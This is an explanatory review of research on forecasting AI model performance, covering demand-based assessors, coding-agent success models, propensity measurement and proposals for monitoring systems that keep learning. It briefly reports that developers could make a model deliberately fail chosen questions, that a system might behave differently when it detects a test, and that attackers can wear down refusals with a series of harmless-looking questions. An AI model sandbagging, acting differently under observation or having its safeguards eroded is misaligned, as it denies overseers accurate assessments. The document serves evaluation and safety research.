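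This helps to show whether forecasts fail on new tasks because the features are poor or because the models are inherently unpredictable, which *100 instances is all you need* left open. The first two assessors in the table use the same type of classifier and the same results, and differ only in how they describe the question. Their AUROCs on held-out benchmarks differ by 0.27, so poor features must have caused much of the failure. However, GloVe is a weak baseline, and the gain over the fine-tuned model is smaller, at 0.055.

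The gain is also smaller for reasoning models. On held-out benchmarks, the demand-based assessor beat the fine-tuned one by 0.086 for GPT-4o and 0.106 for Llama-3.1-405B, but by only 0.006 for o1. The lead was at most 0.044 for the six reasoning models and at least 0.045 for the nine others. The results for reasoning models are more relevant because most leading models now reason before they answer. For these models, using demand levels still made forecasts on unfamiliar benchmarks much better calibrated (an error of 0.015 for o1, compared with 0.095), but hardly improved the ranking of questions.

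Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining drop mainly to their data. The 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands uncovered and contain too few very hard questions for the best models to fail often. They expect an assessor trained on data with better coverage to do as well on new benchmarks as on familiar ones. This is plausible but untested. The held-out benchmarks also consist of text questions with definite answers, so they resemble the training data more closely than a user's request for help with a business plan would.

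### What "88% accuracy" refers to

In *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*, a post about the preprint, Microsoft reported that the system predicted the performance of models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B with about 88% accuracy. A later Microsoft post gave the same figure for new tasks. The preprint does not score its assessors by accuracy. Its closest figure is an AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, compared with 0.870 for Llama-3.1-405B. If the 88% figure comes from this AUROC, it measures how well the assessor ranks successes above failures, not how often its predictions are correct. It would also be wrong for new tasks, since GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.852 on held-out tasks and 0.826 on held-out benchmarks.

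Accuracy would be misleading here, since a predictor that always forecast success would be 84% accurate for o1 without identifying any failures.

The calibration plots are more informative for an operator. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) show that the assessor gave o1 at least a 90% chance of success on 8,926 of the 16,108 questions. The forecasts are well calibrated, so fewer than 10% of those answers should be wrong, compared with 16% of o1's answers overall. An operator who tolerates an error rate of up to 10% could therefore accept o1's answers to at least 55% of the questions. This is the predictably valid region from *PredictaBoard*. The estimate applies only to familiar tasks and a fairly lenient error limit.

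### Objections to the scales

In this study, GPT-4o scores the demands, helps to grade the answers and filter the questions, and is one of the models tested. On familiar tasks, the demand-based assessor separates GPT-4o's successes from its failures better than it does for any other model. The main reason is unlikely to be that GPT-4o gives higher demand scores to questions it tends to get wrong, because both text-based assessors also do best on GPT-4o without using its scores. The filtering may have contributed, because the researchers dropped questions when the graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answers in particular.

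To check GPT-4o's scoring, five of the paper's authors, not including Pacchiardi, rated 900 instances, with three raters per instance, and then met to settle large disagreements. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, the raters' agreement with each other averaged 0.83 before the meeting, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. GPT-4o appears to apply the rubrics much as the team does, though people outside the project might read them differently. Zhou and colleagues expect forecasts to improve as language models get better at scoring. For the *Nature* version, they also tried DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model as scorers.

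Another objection is that the 18 dimensions overlap. Two of the correlations between them exceed 0.8, and both involve the scale for learning and abstraction. The researchers reply that correlations depend on the choice of benchmarks, and that two demands are distinct as long as some task could be high on one and low on the other. This is a fair defence of the scales as explanations, but far fewer are enough for prediction. An assessor with only six of the 19 inputs, including logical reasoning and unguessability, typically had an AUROC 0.01 to 0.03 lower than one with all 19. For o1 on held-out benchmarks, it reached 0.737, higher than the preprint's 0.710 for the full set.

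The choice of rubrics depends partly on judgement. The team adapted them from an earlier taxonomy Hernández-Orallo helped develop, which draws on human psychology, animal cognition and AI research. They acknowledge that every such taxonomy reflects a culture, and intend theirs to be extended. In the *Nature* supplement, they compare it with alternatives such as Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of educational goals, and a single rating of general difficulty.

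An assessor given only atypicality, volume and unguessability also predicts fairly well, which is a more serious problem for the explanatory claim. Much of these models' predictability on benchmarks therefore comes from how familiar, long or guessable the questions are. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the benchmarks, which should control for these factors. It also means that a high AUROC alone does not show that the cognitive scales explain why a model fails.

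The method also does not protect against a developer who wants to mislead evaluators. The researchers warn that a developer could use the public rubrics to make a strong model fail selected questions, producing a believable profile of a weaker one. The method predicts only whether answers are correct. Forecasting harm would require measuring what a system tends to do (its propensities) as well as what it can do.

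The tested models are now old, and their successors would probably answer most of these questions correctly, leaving an assessor few failures to learn from. Even at level 5, the best of the 15 models succeeded well above 0% of the time. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would score every item now rated 5+ on a scale from 5 to 10+, while keeping the existing scores intact. A new model also has to answer either the whole battery or a reduced set of 6,179 questions, which gives nearly the same ability profiles, before it can have its own assessor. Pacchiardi's earlier method needed only 100 reference instances.

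*Scales++* (2025) also uses the scales, but to choose small subsets of benchmark questions that make evaluation cheaper, rather than to forecast individual outcomes. It has GPT-4o rate questions on 16 of the 18 dimensions, leaving out atypicality and volume. Because its purpose is different, it does not test the original paper's results on held-out benchmarks.

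## Extending prediction to agents and to systems that keep learning (2026)

The experiments so far forecast whether a fixed language model would answer one short question correctly. Many systems are now *agents*, meaning language models that use tools to run programs, edit files and work through a job in many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026, about the most that METR's tasks can measure.

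### Forecasts for coding agents

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) forecast whether an agent will complete a given programming task. They work at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the company Fulcrum, and neither Pacchiardi nor his usual co-authors took part.

An agent's success depends on the language model and on the *scaffold*, the surrounding software that supplies its tools and standing instructions. Ge and colleagues give each model an ability $\theta_m$, each scaffold an ability $\theta_s$ and each task a difficulty $\beta_j$, and combine them as

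$$P(\text{success})=\sigma(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta_j), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose a model has an ability of 1, its scaffold has an ability of 0.5, and the task has a difficulty of 2. The combined ability minus the difficulty is −0.5, which gives about a 38% chance of success. A scaffold with an ability of 1.5 would raise that to about 62%. Different leaderboards rarely test the same pairing of model and scaffold, but the same models and scaffolds often recur separately, so estimating their abilities separately lets the researchers pool results from several leaderboards.

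When no agent has attempted a task, the researchers estimate its difficulty from a description. A language model rates the task on criteria such as the specialist knowledge required and how easy the result is to verify, much as GPT-4o rates questions for ability profiles. A linear regression then converts the ratings into a difficulty. The table gives the AUROC on new tasks from four known benchmarks.

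| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate | Ratings of the problem statement | Ratings of all task material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.845 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.750 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.774 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.799 |

The first column of figures comes from giving each agent the same forecast for every task. This would produce an AUROC of 0.5 for a single agent, but the score is higher here because the AUROC pools many agents, so a forecaster gets credit for knowing which agents are strong. The figures therefore aren't comparable with the single-model AUROCs in the earlier studies, and the gain over the average is more informative.

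The last column also overstates what an operator could achieve, because "all task material" includes the reference solution and the tests that grade the agent's work, neither of which a user with a new bug to fix has. With the problem statement alone, the gain over the average was about 0.06 on three benchmarks, and there was no gain on GSO, where agents have to make programs faster. Some of the benefit of seeing the tests may also come from unfair grading, since tests in these benchmarks often check for things the problem statement never mentions.

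When the researchers held out an entire benchmark, forecasts based on ratings of all the task material had an AUROC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 for forecasts based on the model's average success rate. Ge and colleagues describe such forecasts as a coarse first estimate. A version of their model fitted to all the results, including the held-out ones, reached 0.91 on both benchmarks, so the ratings leave out much of what makes a task hard for agents.

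Forecasts for new pairings of a known model and a known scaffold were far better, at 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but these tasks already had results from other agents. The method cannot handle a model or scaffold missing from the data, and it leaves out agents that use several models. It also adds the model's ability to the scaffold's, which assumes that no scaffold suits one model better than another. That may stop being true as developers train models for their own scaffolds.

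### Ability profiles for groups of agents

Forecasting is harder still when agents interact. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), including Hernández-Orallo but not Pacchiardi, estimated ability profiles for entries in the Melting Pot contest. The contest places groups of agents in simulated social situations with unfamiliar partners.

The contest's organisers had marked each of 51 scenarios for 16 demands, such as reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these demands and estimated the probability that each entry had the ability matching each one. Their model multiplies the chances of meeting each demand, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another.

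For several entries, neither these profiles nor ordinary assessors predicted scores well. The researchers interpreted only the profiles that explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. The test was fairly easy because they split the results by blocks of five episodes rather than by scenario, so most test blocks probably came from scenarios already in the training data.

The profiles revealed a weakness in the contest. High-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation, while some lower-scoring entries appeared better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winner had used hand-written rules for particular environments. The top-ranked entry could therefore have been a poor choice for someone who wanted a cooperative agent.

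### What a system tends to do

All these forecasts are about competence, but harm also depends on a system's *propensities*, or what it tends to do. Every leading model could carry out many harmful tasks, so they would all look dangerous from their ability profiles alone. But two models with the same abilities may differ greatly in how often they comply with harmful requests.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), on which Pacchiardi is third author, proposes a way to measure propensities. It assumes that more ability always helps, while a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless model takes the third option and an extremely cautious one takes the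 first.

Each question therefore has an ideal band, from a lower limit $b_l$ to an upper limit $b_u$. For a model with propensity $\theta$, the chance of choosing correctly is

$$P(\text{success})=A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

where $a$ sets how sharply success falls away outside the band and $A$ scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. In the paper's illustration, the band for the gambling question runs from −3 to 1, with higher numbers meaning more caution. If $a$ is 1.65, a model at −1 always chooses correctly, a model at 1 does so about 54% of the time, and a model at 2 about 17%. Removing the upper limit turns the formula into the ordinary ability curve, so abilities and propensities fit in one framework.

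The researchers wrote rubrics for four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 rated the band for each question. Twelve models then answered about 250 easy questions per propensity, under instructions that pushed them to seven different levels, and once with no such instruction. In most cases, the measured propensity had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed level. The method can therefore detect a tendency that researchers create on purpose, but predicting a model's ordinary behaviour in other settings is a harder test.

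The researchers tested whether propensities improve forecasts by giving an assessor each question's propensity ratings as well as its 18 demand levels. They used six existing benchmarks, none designed around a propensity. The AUROC rose by 0.0015 on familiar tasks, which is indistinguishable from chance, and by an average of 0.019 on held-out benchmarks, where forecasts improved for 10 of the 12 models. The gain was about the same on a set of 360 questions chosen because half had no answer in the supplied text, where a tendency to overclaim should matter most.

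These gains are small, and the assessor predicted only whether answers were correct. The study did not try to predict behaviors such as deception or compliance with a dangerous request, which a safety forecast would have to do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents, long tasks and social settings, but leave those to future work.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the rubrics to 28 propensities, several of them closer to safety concerns, such as Machiavellianism and the need for power. Its authors include Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed but not Pacchiardi. A language model wrote 8,376 test questions, each with an intended band, and a second model rated the bands without seeing the intended ones. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends on 83.2%.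 One level is a large difference on a seven-level scale, so many of the questions may not quite match their labels. The paper checks the questions but does not measure the propensities of any AI system.

### Systems that keep learning

An assessor's forecasts can go wrong if the system changes, even when the prompts stay the same. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (May 2026), a position paper led by Pacchiardi, addresses this problem. It argues for a programme of research and reports no new experiments.

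Pacchiardi and colleagues use *continual learning* to mean changes in behaviour that build up automatically from experience after a system's release. This excludes new versions from the developer and single rounds of fine-tuning by a user. They distinguish three levels. At the lowest, a system learns within its context, so earlier turns of a conversation affect its later answers, but only until the session ends. At the next, it writes to a store that lasts between sessions, as chatbots with a memory feature do. At the highest, experience alters the system's own parameters, such as neural network weights. The first two levels are already in wide use, while the third is mostly a subject of research. One system can combine all three.

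The paper models a system's output as a draw from $p(\cdot\mid z_{s,t},x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $z_{s,t}$ is the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$. In a frozen system, $z$ never changes, so test results at release apply to every later copy. If the system keeps learning, two users who send the same prompt may reach it in different states.

The full state is too large to evaluate and differs from one system to the next. The paper therefore summarises it as a *behavioural profile*, a list of capabilities and propensities, much as psychologists describe people by their traits instead of their whole past. The profile leaves out the system's tools and permissions, and specific facts it has stored, such as a password. Both can greatly affect how much harm a system can do, so a copy could become more dangerous even if its profile stayed the same.

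A profile can worsen if safety training wears away, if a change in one propensity affects another that seems unrelated, or if skill in one field grows at the expense of the rest. An attacker can cause such changes, for instance by asking a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that gradually weaken a model's refusals. Ordinary use may cause them too. For example, a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations might get worse at reasoning about patients' privacy.

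The evidence is strongest for learning in context, where models already lose accuracy in long conversations and users can gradually weaken the models' safeguards. For the other levels, the paper argues mainly by analogy with deliberate training. In one case, rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. In another, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in much broader settings. These cases make drift after release plausible, but they don't show how common it would be.

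### Mapping and forecasting behaviour

Retesting a system after every change would be ideal but is infeasible when millions of copies are learning separately, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two other goals. *Landscape characterisation* maps the profiles a system can reach and how likely it is to reach them, under normal use and under attack. *Trajectory forecasting* predicts how one deployed copy will change, given its current state and the inputs it is about to receive.

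For the mapping, evaluators would build *trajectory elicitation sandboxes*, test environments that put a system through long interactions over many sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues want the sandboxes to include scripted inputs, simulated users who react to the system's answers, and runs in which the system chooses its own next step. At intervals, evaluators would switch off learning, measure the profile, and let the run continue. A system that detects the test might behave differently, which would distort the map.

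OpenAI found that a cheaper method, replaying recorded conversations and regenerating the next turn, can often substitute for a simulated environment, according to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). But a recorded user cannot react to a new answer, so replay seems poorly suited to studying how a system and its user change each other over months.

The sandbox records would then provide training data for *predictive monitors*. Each training example pairs a state and a series of later interactions with the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. A monitor resembles an anticipative assessor but predicts a future profile instead of the outcome of one prompt. It should also give calibrated probabilities and warn when a copy is becoming harder to predict. Its task is harder than the assessor's because it has to account for how, over a long period, the system's answers influence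 what its user does next.

The paper cites one early example, a statistical model by Bigelow and others that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes Continual Learning Bench, which tests whether agents improve with experience. The agents query unfamiliar databases repeatedly and have to adapt when the structure changes. This test covers only the capability half of a profile.

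### Two obstacles

Pacchiardi and colleagues raise two objections to their own plan, both from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

A monitor can only work if similar states and inputs lead to similar profiles. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. Weather forecasts fail beyond a certain horizon, even though the equations are well understood, because nobody can measure the atmosphere precisely enough. If the gap between two copies of an AI system doubled every session, measuring their starting states a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about ten sessions. Chaos is plausible at all three levels, since each involves complicated non-linear updates, but the paper doesn't measure how fast such gaps grow in real systems.

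Mapping has a different weakness because a system may have several *attractors*, stable patterns of behaviour that it settles into depending on where it starts. The paper's example is a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores several patterns. If it starts near one pattern, it settles on that one, and an observer learns nothing about the others. In an AI system with memory, stored notes could influence what it retrieves and writes next, so that a habit reinforces itself. Every test run might settle into harmless behaviour even though a rare series of inputs would lead to different behaviour.

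In principle, a single example can establish either problem. Two nearly identical copies that quickly diverge would demonstrate sensitivity, and one run that ends in a new stable pattern would demonstrate another attractor. In practice, evaluators would need repeated runs, because these systems choose their outputs partly at random and two copies can differ by chance. A finite set of tests can't rule out either problem, because it covers only some of the possible states and inputs.

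Testing can still put an upper bound on the risk in ordinary use. If 300 simulated runs all end well, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of runs of that kind would end badly. This guarantee depends on the simulation resembling real use, and it offers little protection against attackers, who search for the rare cases that end badly.

### Remedies and replies

Since these obstacles depend on how a system learns, Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to choose learning methods that make them less severe. They suggest four directions:

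- *Contractive* update rules bring nearby states closer together over time, so small differences fade instead of growing.
- Developers can choose what drives the system's exploration. Curiosity takes a system into states that tests would otherwise miss but makes it more sensitive to small differences. A drive to avoid surprise steadies it but may trap it in one pattern.
- Gated adaptation stops a system from accumulating more experience than monitors can reliably forecast.
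- Circuit-breakers pause learning or undo it when a monitor loses track of where the system is heading.

Circuit-breakers seem the most practical of these, because they only require detecting when the monitor's forecasts have become unreliable. All four are voluntary and may make a product less useful to its customers. The paper leaves regulation to future work.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also respond to several objections. To the claim that existing output filters are sufficient, they reply that filters will still catch plainly harmful text but may miss new kinds of behaviour or catch them too late. Developers already explore possible behaviours by attacking and fine-tuning their models before release, but the researchers argue that this ignores what a particular copy experiences later. Others would borrow methods from traditional online learning, but the researchers point out that those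 systems learn a few well-defined tasks, so evaluators can test all of them after each step. Some critics say that users already build agents too varied to test before release. The researchers agree that this is a problem and consider their approach part of the solution.

The most serious objection is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. The paper concedes that this may be true and says only experiments can settle it. This is a reasonable argument for running the experiments, but it gives operators no grounds for relying on monitors in the meantime.

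In *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, researchers at Aether adopt the three levels as one way to define milestones and recommend building both sandboxes and monitors. They say continual learning "largely doesn't exist yet in LLMs", but they use the term more narrowly than Pacchiardi, who includes ordinary chat memory. Their own priority is to keep what a system learns in plain text that people can read, edit and delete. Even if long-range forecasts fail, an operator could then inspect a copy's memory and remove a harmful entry. The researchers have not worked out whether evaluators can get around the two obstacles.
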